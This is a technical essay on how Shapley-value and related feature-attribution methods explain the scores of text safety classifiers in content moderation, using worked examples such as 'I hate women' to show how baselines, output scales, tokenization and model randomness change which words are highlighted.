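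Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, reject both versions for questions about causes in the world. When a salary model's input shows that an employee has a degree, the conditional version also adjusts the employee's age, even though getting a degree doesn't change a person's age. Their alternative requires a diagram of which features cause which, and that seems hard to draw for the words of a post.

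Being true to the model also limits what a reviewer can learn about the post from an attribution. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models across 24 datasets. In more than a third of cases, models with identical predictions gave importance to different features. A platform could therefore replace its classifier with one of another type, flag the same posts, and show reviewers different words in red.

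### Score, log-odds or flag

The analyst must also decide which output to explain. The attributions of 0.50 and 0.40 in "I hate women" are for the classifier's score. The analyst could instead explain the flag, which is 1 if the score is over 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Neither word alone produces a flag, but the two together do. Whichever word is added second therefore changes the flag from 0 to 1, and averaged over the two orders, each word gets 0.5.

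The threshold now affects the reasons as well as the decision. If the website lowers it to 0.25, "hate" alone is enough for a flag and "women" alone is not, so "hate" gets 1 and "women" gets 0, even though the classifier and the post haven't changed.

On the log-odds scale, "hate" gets 3.44 and "women" gets 2.90, nearly the same ratio as on the probability scale. But the share of the rise that requires both words falls from almost half to about an eighth. Whether the classifier reacts mainly to the combination or to the separate words therefore depends on the scale.

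Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, examined how far such disagreements can go. In simple statistical models with two independent features, they compared attributions for the log-odds, the probability and the yes-or-no decision. The three could differ on the starting value, which feature was most important, and whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. Attributions for the decision also jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical cases on either side of it can get very different explanations. This is awkward for moderation because some websites send reviewers the comments that score close to the threshold.

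Explaining the flag answers the reviewer's question most literally, but it doesn't show how far the text was over the threshold. Explaining the score keeps that information and avoids the flag's jump at the threshold.

### Tokens, words or phrases

The axioms treat each player as an indivisible unit, and the analyst chooses the units. If the analyst treats "hate women" as a single phrase, it gets the full 0.90, and the credit no longer has to be divided between the words.

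Splitting text into smaller units can reverse a ranking. Suppose the classifier's tokenizer splits "women" into two fragments, and neither has any effect without the other. The 0.44 that needs the whole expression is now split among three players instead of two, and the fragments of "women" get two of the three shares. "Hate" gets 0.43, and the fragments together get 0.47. Adding up the token values within each word, as Islam and Surdeanu did for their prompt classifier, would therefore put "women" first, while attributing to whole words puts "hate" first. Both calculations are exact and satisfy all four axioms. Tokenizers tend to split rare and misspelt words, which include many slurs, so the effect could often matter in moderation.

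Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem with duplicated features under the conditional version. Counting a second copy of a feature as a separate player changes the credit of every feature, even when the model's predictions stay the same. They imagine two fairness audits of the same model, one of which includes a harmless feature that perfectly matches a sensitive one. The audits would report different numbers for the sensitive feature, though neither would contain a mistake.

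### Whether an average is a reason

Even if the analyst has settled all these choices, Kumar and colleagues doubt that the result would be what people mean by a reason. One of their objections is to linearity, which they call additivity. The other axioms express some idea of fairness, but it is less obvious why the sum of two games should matter. They quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". It suits models that add up separate effects. But if a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent and average zero, every feature gets the same attribution, whatever its value. Similarly, the equal split of the flag in "I hate women" shows only that both words were needed.

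Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that, without linearity, the other axioms allow a rule that divides the credit equally among all features that have any effect. Even in a simple additive model, this rule would give a trivial feature as much credit as a decisive one.

Kumar and colleagues also criticize averaging. They draw on social science research by Tim Miller, who found that people explain an event by contrasting it with something else that could have happened, and mention only the one or two causes that matter for the contrast. A Shapley value averages over every possible contrast. In an example they take from this literature, beetles grow long wings if the temperature is right and they have either of two mutations. People would name the temperature as the cause, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Dividing credit among all three doesn't match this way of explaining events.

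"I hate women and girls" has the same structure, with "hate" as the necessary word. Its Shapley value is 0.67, against 0.17 each for "women" and "girls", so a reviewer who looks only at the strongest colour gets the answer that people would give. The values can't show that "women" and "girls" are substitutes, and that deleting just one of them would leave the flag in place.

Defenders can also partly answer the objection about contrast. The choice of baseline sets the contrast, as in the comparison with "I hate" followed by a mask. Chen and Guo add that linearity lets an analyst explain why a model preferred one label to another by subtracting one label's attributions from the other's. For instance, a reviewer could see why a guard model chose "harassment" over "hate speech".

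Researchers also disagree about what counts as equal treatment. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that adds two numbers, each of which can be 1 or 2. When both are 2, the random-baseline and conditional versions give more credit to whichever number is less often 2. They see this as a failure of symmetry, because the model treats the two numbers alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that the result makes sense, because the attributions explain why the output is above average and the more unusual value contributes more to that. No theorem can settle this disagreement, because it is about what the reader wants to know.

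### When the model's output is random

The axioms assume that a group of words has one fixed score. A guard model that writes out its reasoning may give a different verdict each time it reads the same text, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) worked out which axioms still hold when the verdict varies.

Efficiency is the axiom that fails when the model's score for the same words varies between runs. In "I hate women", the score for "hate" alone adds to the credit of "hate" and reduces the credit of "women". These two uses normally cancel out. But if the analyst runs the model separately for each use and gets 0.35 the first time and 0.25 the second, they don't cancel, and the attributions add up to 0.95 instead of 0.90. Averaging several runs for each group of words makes the error smaller but doesn't restore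 the guarantee.

Naudot and colleagues count symmetry and dummy as satisfied only if the equal effects show up in the runs. This guarantee is weak because a word that the model ignores will rarely show an effect of exactly zero when every run is a little different, so it will usually get some colour.

Saving the first result for each group and reusing it restores all three axioms and requires fewer calls to the model. In a test where GPT-4.1 mini suggested diagnoses from lists of symptoms, attributions from saved results agreed more consistently with the full calculation than did two shortcuts that use less compute. But Naudot and colleagues warn that saved results can make the model look less random than it is. If a guard model flags a borderline post six times out of ten, a reviewer should know that, and attributions based on a single run would hide it.

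### What an analyst should report

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for stating them. Their worked examples are a credit model and an image classifier. The table applies the checklist to the attributions of 0.50 and 0.40 for "I hate women", with a mask token as the baseline.

| Item to report | "I hate women" |
|---|---|
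| Model and output | Invented classifier; the score, on the probability scale |
| Units and display | Whole words; red raises the score and blue lowers it |
| Baseline | A mask token for each absent word; starting score 0.02 |
| Value function | Single baseline |
| Sampling of groups or orders | None; all six orders |
| Axioms | All four hold for this value function |
| Approximation error and random seeds | None; exact calculation |
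| Sanity check, such as whether the attributions change when the model's weights are random | Not done |
| Tests of faithfulness and stability | Not done |
| Known weaknesses | Masked texts look unlike real posts; almost half of the rise needs both words |

The checklist is a proposal that no regulator or journal requires. Most of it is for the engineers who build the display, since a reviewer with hundreds of posts to read has no time for ten items. The reviewer mainly needs to know which output the colours explain and what the text is compared with. The two empty rows are the more serious gap, because an attribution can satisfy every axiom before anyone has tested whether it describes the classifier correctly.

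## Proofs that attributions can mislead about what the classifier would do

Suppose a classifier gives blank text a score of 0 and flags any post that scores above 0.5. In the post "Idiot! Moron!", each insult scores 0.9 alone, and the two together also score 0.9. In "Drop dead", each word scores 0 alone, and the two together score 0.9.

| | "Idiot! Moron!" | "Drop dead" |
|---|---|---|
| Score with either word alone | 0.9 | 0 |
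| Score with both words | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Removal effect of each word | 0 | 0.9 |

A word's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the classifier's score, averaged over every order in which the words could be added. In "Idiot! Moron!", whichever insult is added first raises the score by 0.9, and the other adds nothing. In "Drop dead", only the word added last raises the score, also by 0.9. All four words therefore get a value of 0.45, and a reviewer would see them in the same shade of red. These values are exact and satisfy all the Shapley axioms, but they don't show that deleting "dead" would stop the classifier from flagging the post, while deleting "moron" would change nothing.

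A reviewer who decides that a word doesn't break the policy, for example because it is a quotation or a reclaimed slur, has good reason to ask whether the classifier would have flagged the post without it. The reviewer can't tell this from the attribution colours, though they appear to show it.

In a two-word post, a word's Shapley value is the average of two numbers: how much the word adds to the score of a blank text, and its removal effect, which is how much the score drops when the word is deleted from the full post. A value of 0.45 is consistent with any removal effect from 0 to 0.9. The removal effect has even less weight in longer posts, because a word comes last in only 1/*n* of the orders in which *n* words can be added. In a 50-word post it has 2% of the weight, and the other 98% goes to the word's effect in texts that are missing other words too.

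A word with no highlight colour can also decide the flag. Suppose the sarcastic post "lovely women drivers" scores 0.6, "lovely" alone scores 0.1, "women drivers", treated as one unit, scores 0.4, and a blank text scores 0.3. Adding "lovely" to the blank text lowers the score by 0.2, and adding it to "women drivers" raises the score by 0.2. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, which is 0. But deleting "lovely" from the post would lower the score to 0.4 and clear the flag.

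Very high attributions are safer to rely on in very short texts. If scores run from 0 to 1, removing a word with an attribution of 0.85 from a two-word post must lower the score by at least 0.70. In a ten-word post, removing a word with the same attribution could leave the score unchanged.

### A limit on what anyone can infer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a theorem about this kind of ambiguity for every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is the efficiency axiom with the model's average output on the baseline as the starting score. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

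The theorem treats the user of an attribution as someone running a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed within some range, and has two candidate answers, such as "it would stay the same" and "it would change". To choose between them, the user may apply any rule at all to the attributions, even one with a random element. Specificity is the chance that the rule keeps the first answer when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that it picks the second when that is true. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

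$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

The two insulting posts show why. Both have the values 0.45 and 0.45, so any rule based only on those values must treat them alike. If the rule outputs "deleting a word would clear this post" with probability *q*, it is right about "Drop dead" with probability *q* and about "Idiot! Moron!" with probability 1 − *q*, so the two probabilities always add up to 1.

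Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user asks about. The second is that the family of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

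The proof relies on the distance between the input and the baseline. A classifier might score posts only by their share of capital letters, giving 0.4 to the baseline, a post with no capitals, and 0.9 to the flagged post, which has 60% capitals. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between these scores, so the attribution to capitals must be 0.5. The score could still be rising at 60%, or it could have peaked at 50% and be falling. The attribution is the same in both cases, but using slightly fewer capitals would lower the score in the first and raise it in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both, because its scores farther from the input can be adjusted to produce that attribution.

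The gradient at the input would show whether the classifier is sensitive to a small enough change in the capitals. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can perfectly detect this kind of sensitivity, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients are not guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

### From continuous features to words

The theorem as proved does not cover features that record only whether a word is present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but these features have only two. If a classifier depended on a single word, and the baseline was the absence of that word, the attribution would equal the effect of removing it, because there would be no intermediate values over which the score could vary.

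The problem returns with two words, this time because the effect of one word can depend on whether the other is present. "Idiot! Moron!" and "Drop dead" differ in this respect. The failure can therefore occur with only two words and four scores, without continuous inputs or a large neural network.

The theorem matters more for questions about replacing a word, since a position in a sentence can hold thousands of words. An attribution for "muslim" with a mask token as the baseline compares "muslim" with the mask. It does not reliably show what the score would be with "christian" in the same place, which someone checking for bias would want to know.

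### Asking the classifier directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then querying the model. To find out whether a feature matters, they sample nearby inputs at random and conclude that it does if the output changes enough on any of them. This method never identifies a feature as mattering when it doesn't, and with enough samples it misses almost none that do, provided there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. But it can require many model calls. In their example, detecting whether a 5% change in ten features moves the output by more than 1% takes about 20,000 calls for a sensitivity above 90%.

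Deleting words one at a time takes much less compute. A 50-word post needs 50 extra calls, which would take about 0.4 seconds with the small classifier timed earlier and 3 seconds with the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. The display could then show, for each word, whether the classifier would still flag the post without it.

Deleting one word at a time can also miss words that matter. Deleting either word from "Idiot! Moron!" leaves the score unchanged, so a reviewer might conclude that neither matters. Only deleting both lowers the score, which shows that each insult can substitute for the other. Testing all 1,225 pairs of words in a 50-word post would take about as many classifier runs as a Shapley estimate from 25 sampled orders.

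### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP software's feature rankings with those given by exact Shapley values, using classifiers small enough for the exact values to be computed. The two rankings almost never matched. The exact values also often disagreed with a logical definition of feature relevance.

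In their definition, a set of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Equivalently, an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.

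*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features. The numbers here are changed to look like a safety classifier's scores. The classifier gives a score of 0.6 to every post with a quotation tag, perhaps because its developers want people to look at quotations. Without the tag, a post scores 0.8 if it contains a slur and 0 if it doesn't.

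| | With the slur | Without the slur |
|---|---|---|
| With the quotation tag | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Without the tag | 0.8 | 0 |

The post contains both the tag and the slur, so it scores 0.6. The tag alone guarantees that score, so the slur is irrelevant. To compute Shapley values, Létoffé and colleagues average over the features that are not fixed, treating every combination as equally likely. The starting score is therefore 0.5, the average of all four cells. Fixing the tag gives 0.6, fixing the slur gives 0.7, and fixing both gives 0.6. The tag adds 0.1 if it is fixed first and subtracts 0.1 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0. The slur adds 0.2 if it is fixed first and nothing if it is fixed second, so its value is 0.1. Only the slur is highlighted, even though the reviewer could delete it without changing the score. In the original version, the relevant feature gets 0 and the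 irrelevant one gets 0.25.

Switching to a fixed baseline with neither tag nor slur doesn't help. The slur then gets 0.4 and the tag 0.2.

The problem extends beyond two features. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva proved that for every number of yes-or-no features from four up, there is a classifier for which an irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. Their four-feature example outputs 1 only when the fourth feature is 1 and exactly one of the other three is 0. If all four are 1, the output is 0. The first three features guarantee this on their own, so the fourth is irrelevant, yet it gets 0.17 while each of the others gets −0.12.

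### Replies and corrected scores

The NeurIPS conference rejected that paper in 2023. Huang and Marques-Silva answered several objections to their work in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). One objection was that they had picked an unfavourable version of the Shapley value, and a baseline version might do better. They replied that baselines produced even more misleading scores in their first experiments.

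A more serious objection is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things, so a disagreement between them refutes neither. Huang and Marques-Silva replied that any meaning they could imagine for the scores would mislead people when the two disagree. They also quoted earlier advocates of Shapley values, who had promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a score of zero.

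The quotation example is consistent with the dummy axiom. Under the axiom, a feature has "no influence" only if it never changes the value of any group, and the slur changes the value of some groups because it matters in posts without the tag. But a reviewer looking at the tagged post is unlikely to understand that the red reflects the slur's effect in other posts.

Logical relevance also has problems, one of which is that it depends on what counts as the prediction. If the classifier flags everything above 0.5, a slur guarantees a flag with or without the tag, so the slur is relevant to the flag even though it was irrelevant to the exact score. Logical relevance is also a very strict standard for text. "I hate women" would be sufficient for a flag only if no surrounding words could prevent the flag, and "It is wrong to say" might. In a long post, a minimal sufficient set could include most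 of the words.

Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function for the misleading scores and keep the Shapley formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposed replacements for the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) then adopted a value function that equals 1 when the fixed features are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature gets credit when adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient, just as a 1954 measure of voting power credits a voter for turning a losing group into a winning one. Under this value function, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the quotation example, the tag gets 1 and the slur gets 0.

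These corrected scores still can't distinguish the two insulting posts, because every word in both gets one half. Either word is sufficient for the flag in "Idiot! Moron!", while "Drop dead" needs both. The list of minimal sufficient sets shows this difference by containing "idiot" and "moron" as two separate sets, but "drop" and "dead" as a single set. A reviewer would learn more from that list than from any division of credit, but for a neural network, checking that a few words guarantee a flag in every possible context is computationally very hard.

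### Correlated features and retrained classifiers

Platforms retrain their classifiers, which creates a further problem when features are correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and checked the proof by computer. Here, a ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do, so the theorem does not address whether the attributions themselves are accurate. A ranking is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce, and complete if it ranks every pair of features without ties. This sense of completeness is unrelated to the one in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

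The words "Ku" and "Klux" nearly always occur together, so a classifier can learn to rely on either. Suppose one training run produces a model in which "Ku" has the higher attribution, and another run, with a different random seed, produces a model in which "Klux" does. A complete ranking has to place one word above the other, say "Ku" above "Klux". A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second. This proof requires only that training can produce both kinds of model, a condition Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property.

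The paper shows that this property is unavoidable for standard training methods when the correlated features play equivalent roles in the data. Either order of two such features is then equally likely in a training run. The order can become stable if one feature has a larger true effect. In simulations with a correlation of 0.5, it stopped flipping once the effects differed by 0.2, but with a correlation of 0.99 it still flipped 48% of the time at a difference of 1.0. The paper's two sets of results for a correlation of 0.9 disagree. Flipping ends at a difference of 0.2 in one set but still occurs 19% of the time at 0.7 in the other, so it is uncertain how large the difference must be for the order to become stable.

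Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features are useful in general. But a reviewer needs an explanation of the one model that flagged the post, and an average taken mostly over other models could be wrong about that one. The theorem means that even retraining the same type of classifier can change which words are highlighted in red, so a reviewer handling an appeal a month later may see a different explanation. The theorem is about rankings averaged over many inputs, but Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single cases are, on average, at least as unstable.

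### Worst cases and typical classifiers

A theorem that no rule works for every model does not show how often a sensible rule fails on the models people train. For example, Huang and Marques-Silva prove that with ten yes-or-no features, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at least 2<sup>247</sup> − 1 of the 2<sup>1024</sup> possible classifiers. That is a tiny fraction, but they call the bound loose, and the true share could be much larger.

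Published models also misrank features. In a decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, at least one irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible patients, or 19.7%. The figure was 16.8% in a textbook tree for judging ripeness, and it ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% in five other classifiers. The percentages for the trees count every combination of features equally, including combinations that may never occur in practice. Even in these cases, the top of the ranking can be right. For one patient, age was in every minimal sufficient set and had by far the highest attribution, 0.36. The misranking was further down, where the absence of skin spots, which was irrelevant, got −0.14. That is larger in magnitude than the 0.04 that two relevant features each got.

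Bilodeau and colleagues tested their theorem's predictions on neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions could reveal which way the output moved, or whether it moved much. Gradients and other local methods did much better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, so the failure isn't limited to specially constructed models. However, small changes to a number are a hard test for methods that compare the input with a distant baseline. Deleting a word moves the text towards the masked baseline, so SHAP may well do better there.

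Caraker and colleagues found that feature rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets. Some of the instability in their experiments came from the test data, because each run used a different split. On a breast cancer dataset, 37% of feature pairs were unstable when the test set varied and 23% when it was fixed.

How much this matters for a given safety classifier depends on how strongly words interact in its score. If the log-odds were a plain sum of word weights, each word's Shapley value on that scale, with a fixed baseline, would equal the effect of removing it, and the colours would correctly show reviewers that effect. Models like BERT process words in context, so their word effects don't simply add up, and the discrepancy is larger in some posts than in others. A platform can check each post by deleting the highlighted words one at a time and in pairs, which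 takes 15 extra calls to the classifier for five highlighted words.

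## Experiments on how to represent an absent word

Testing a flag by deleting words requires a score for a post with something missing, as does every step of a Shapley calculation. A player in Shapley's glove market can simply be absent, but a text classifier has no setting for a missing word. To remove "hate" from "I hate women", the analyst has to give the classifier a different text, such as "I women" or a sentence with a filler token in the gap, and the classifier scores that text like any other.

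In a 50-word post, about half the weight of each Shapley value falls on texts with at least 25 words missing, because a word is equally likely to be added at any point in a random order. Researchers call such a text out-of-distribution if it is unlike anything in the model's training data. The model still outputs a score for it, but its training did little to determine that score.

### Ways to remove a word

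| Method | "I hate women" without "hate" | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "I women" | The shorter text is a fair comparison | Grammar breaks, and deleting a word like "not" reverses the meaning |
| Padding token | The filler that makes texts in a batch equally long | The model treats it as nothing | Models normally skip padding, so it may have no sensible meaning inside a sentence |
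| Mask token | The token that marks a hidden word in BERT's training | The model treats it as an unknown word | Fine-tuning usually includes no masks, and many language models never learned one |
| Zero embedding | A list of zeros in place of the word's embedding | Zeros carry no information | The zeros may lie close to a real word |
| Attention mask | The same text, but the model can't use "hate" when processing the other words | Ignoring a word is the same as not having it | The model has rarely processed sentences with such gaps |
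| Sampled replacement | "I table women", and other random words | The random meanings average out | Many of the sentences are nonsense |
| Text from a language model | "I love women", "I respect women" | The language model knows what else could stand there | It may write another insult, and its habits affect the attribution |

Random sampling is a form of the interventional value function, and filling gaps with a language model is a form of the conditional one.

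Researchers have not settled on how to represent an absent word. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses the attention mask instead of deleting the word, because deletion shifts the positions of the other tokens and requires tokenizing the text again. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, replaces words in the question with the padding token.

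### A second baseline for "I hate women"

The analyst computed the attributions of 0.50 for "hate" and 0.40 for "women" by replacing absent words with a mask token. Suppose the analyst uses padding instead, and the score for "hate" alone rises from 0.30 to 0.70. The other scores stay at 0.02 for no words, 0.20 for "women" alone and 0.92 for both.

"Hate" now adds 0.68 if it arrives before "women" and 0.72 if it arrives after, so its Shapley value is 0.70. "Women" adds 0.18 if it arrives before "hate" and 0.22 if it arrives after, which averages 0.20.

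| | Mask token | Padding token |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "hate" alone | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Attribution of "hate" | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Attribution of "women" | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Part of the rise that needs both words | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Removal effect of "women" | 0.62 | 0.22 |

The classifier, post and flag are the same in both displays, and each pair of attributions adds up to 0.90. But the two words have similar colours in the first display, while in the second, one word is coloured strongly and the other weakly.

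Checking the flag by removing words doesn't avoid the problem. With a threshold of 0.5, replacing "women" with a mask clears the flag, but replacing it with padding does not. An analyst can at least repeat the calculation with two or three baselines and highlight only the words that rank high under all of them.

### Experiments on small models, 2021 to 2024

The older experiments used models such as BERT, which are much smaller than most guard models but similar to many fine-tuned safety classifiers.

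*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a BERT model trained to rate the sentiment of single words. To explain a rating, the analyst replaces the word with a mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's score for a lone mask, which never occurred in the sentiment training. That score depends largely on factors such as the random seed. The attribution is still true as a description of the model's output, since the model does give that score, but people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data.

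To compare methods, Hase and colleagues trained ten versions each of BERT and the related model RoBERTa on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the fall in accuracy. Accuracy fell least with the mask token and the attention mask. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero embeddings than with mask tokens. With replacements from a language model, it was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best method.

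That last result needs careful interpretation, because accuracy only roughly measures how unusual a text is for a model. If a language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "terrible" where the original had "wonderful", the new sentence is normal, but a correct classifier will now disagree with the original label.

As their main remedy, Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of the tokens removed, and keep the original label. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. For BERT on sentence pairs, removing tokens reduced accuracy by up to 22.9 points less than before, and the choice of filler made almost no difference. If the platform deploys the retrained model, the attributions also describe the model that makes the decisions.

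During this training, a hateful post keeps its label even if the removed tokens include the slur, so the classifier learns how often posts with the remaining words are hateful. This moves the attributions towards the conditional version. A harmless word that often appears near slurs could then get credit for predicting them.

#### Mask or padding

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for representing an absent word with the mask token. Enguehard reasons that the padding token is untrained, so its embedding could lie near a word with a definite meaning, whereas the mask token has replaced all kinds of words in training. On three small models and three film-review datasets, Integrated Gradients worked much better with masks than with padding.

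The paper's own method fades in one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. It worked about equally well with either token. Before rescaling, each word's attribution is its removal effect, which takes one extra call to the model to compute. For "I hate women" with a mask, that gives 0.72 and 0.62, so the attributions no longer add up to the rise in the score.

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask. They followed the advice that a baseline's output should be near zero, and measured the output for texts made up entirely of one filler. Some outputs are above 1, so they are not probabilities.

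| Length in tokens | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

By this standard, the mask is nearly neutral for texts of 25 tokens or more, but not for a comment as short as "Drop dead". Sinha Roy and Kundu suspect that padding performs poorly because training changed its embedding, which is the opposite of Enguehard's explanation. Both papers tested attributions by masking or removing the words ranked as important, so their tests also depend on how an absent word is represented.

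#### Learning the baseline

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, tried to calculate the right baseline. For example, a model that outputs (*x* − 2)(*y* − 3) gives 1 when *x* = 3 and *y* = 4. If the baselines are 2 for *x* and 3 for *y*, replacing either input with its baseline brings the output to zero, and each input gets a Shapley value of 0.5. If both baselines are 1, the output with both inputs at baseline is 2, and the Shapley values are −1 for *x* and 0 for *y*.

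The first pair of baselines needs one piece to explain the output, the joint effect of *x* and *y*, while the second pair needs four, including the starting output. Ren and colleagues therefore define the correct baseline as the one that leaves the fewest sizeable pieces. On randomly generated formulas with known baselines, their method found about 98% of the baselines. However, the correct answers in this test follow from the same preference for simplicity. The main experiments also used formulas, tables and images rather than text.

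The rule can give different answers for the same sentence, such as "I hate women", depending on how we apply it. If we ignore pieces smaller than 0.05, the mask token leaves three pieces and padding leaves two, so padding is the better choice. But counting every piece takes too long for real inputs, so in practice the method penalizes pieces that involve few features. Single words account for 0.46 of the rise with the mask token and 0.86 with padding, so the mask token is the better choice under this penalty.

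### Results on larger language models

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters. One was fine-tuned for each classification task, and the other was the standard instruction-following version. An altered text counted as out-of-distribution if it was more surprising to the model than 99% of the original texts. The table gives the share of altered film-review sentences that were out-of-distribution. The ranges cover three attribution methods for choosing which words to replace and, in the last row, three editors.

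| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Attention mask | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Text from another language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

For the instruction-following model, the mask token was the worst of these four and text from a language model was the best, nearly the reverse of Hase and colleagues' results. The results differ partly because this test measures whether the text looks normal, while theirs measured whether the classifier still gave the original answer.

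The fine-tuned model's figures may be low because it copes well with gaps, or because fine-tuning made it worse at recognizing strange text, as earlier work cited by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh suggests. Their ranking of attribution methods by faithfulness favours the first explanation, since the fine-tuned model gave similar rankings with every kind of replacement. The instruction-following model's rankings agreed only when a language model wrote the replacements. The choice of replacement is therefore probably riskier for a general model that judges posts from a prompt than for a fine-tuned classifier, though this evidence comes from one small model on ordinary text.

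Given the results for Gemma, it is hard to accept that the mask token is harmless in a language model without measuring its effect in that model. Some researchers still treat it as harmless in all of them. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, masks words in 50 open models and asserts that this adds no out-of-distribution artifacts.

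A poorly chosen filler can affect a model's output much more than the missing text does. *OmniTrace* (2026) reports that giving every token in a text passage the same average embedding lowered the log-probability of the model's answer by 1.70 nats per token, making the answer's tokens less than a fifth as likely on average. The drop was the same whichever passage was hidden. With blank tokens, the drop was 0.03 nats per token, or about 3% in probability.

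Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, argue that a correction that takes little compute can fix much of this. They use "missingness bias" to mean a shift in how often the model predicts each class when features are missing. In one case, a model recognized a brain tumour on a scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions, though the tumour was still visible. They leave the model unchanged and fit a linear adjustment to its outputs, so that predictions for incomplete inputs match those for complete inputs as closely as possible. They recommend a separate adjustment for each proportion of missing features.

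The adjustment often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. These tests included Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, but the improvement in SHAP attributions that Sridhar and colleagues report is for brain scans.

The same correction may not suit moderation. If one slur is the only thing wrong with a post, masking it should change the prediction to "safe". Across many posts, masking half the words should therefore clear many flags. The bias measure would count this as an error, and the correction would push the scores back up.

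### A language model trained with gaps

The start-up Guide Labs went further and included gaps in a language model's original training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, Steerling-8B. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns to restore tokens that have been replaced with masks. The share of masked tokens varies at random from none to all, so its training includes nearly empty texts as well as nearly complete ones.

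Madsen and colleagues argue that an attribution is valid only if the model was trained on the kind of altered inputs used to compute it. By that standard, an ordinary autoregressive model has no valid baseline, because it never learned to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as missing information. Their model learned to treat the mask token that way.

The argument is convincing for a model that has had only ordinary training. It matters less for a platform that fine-tunes its own guard model, because the platform can include masked texts in the fine-tuning data, as Hase and colleagues did with BERT. Madsen and colleagues accept this option but expect it to give weaker guarantees.

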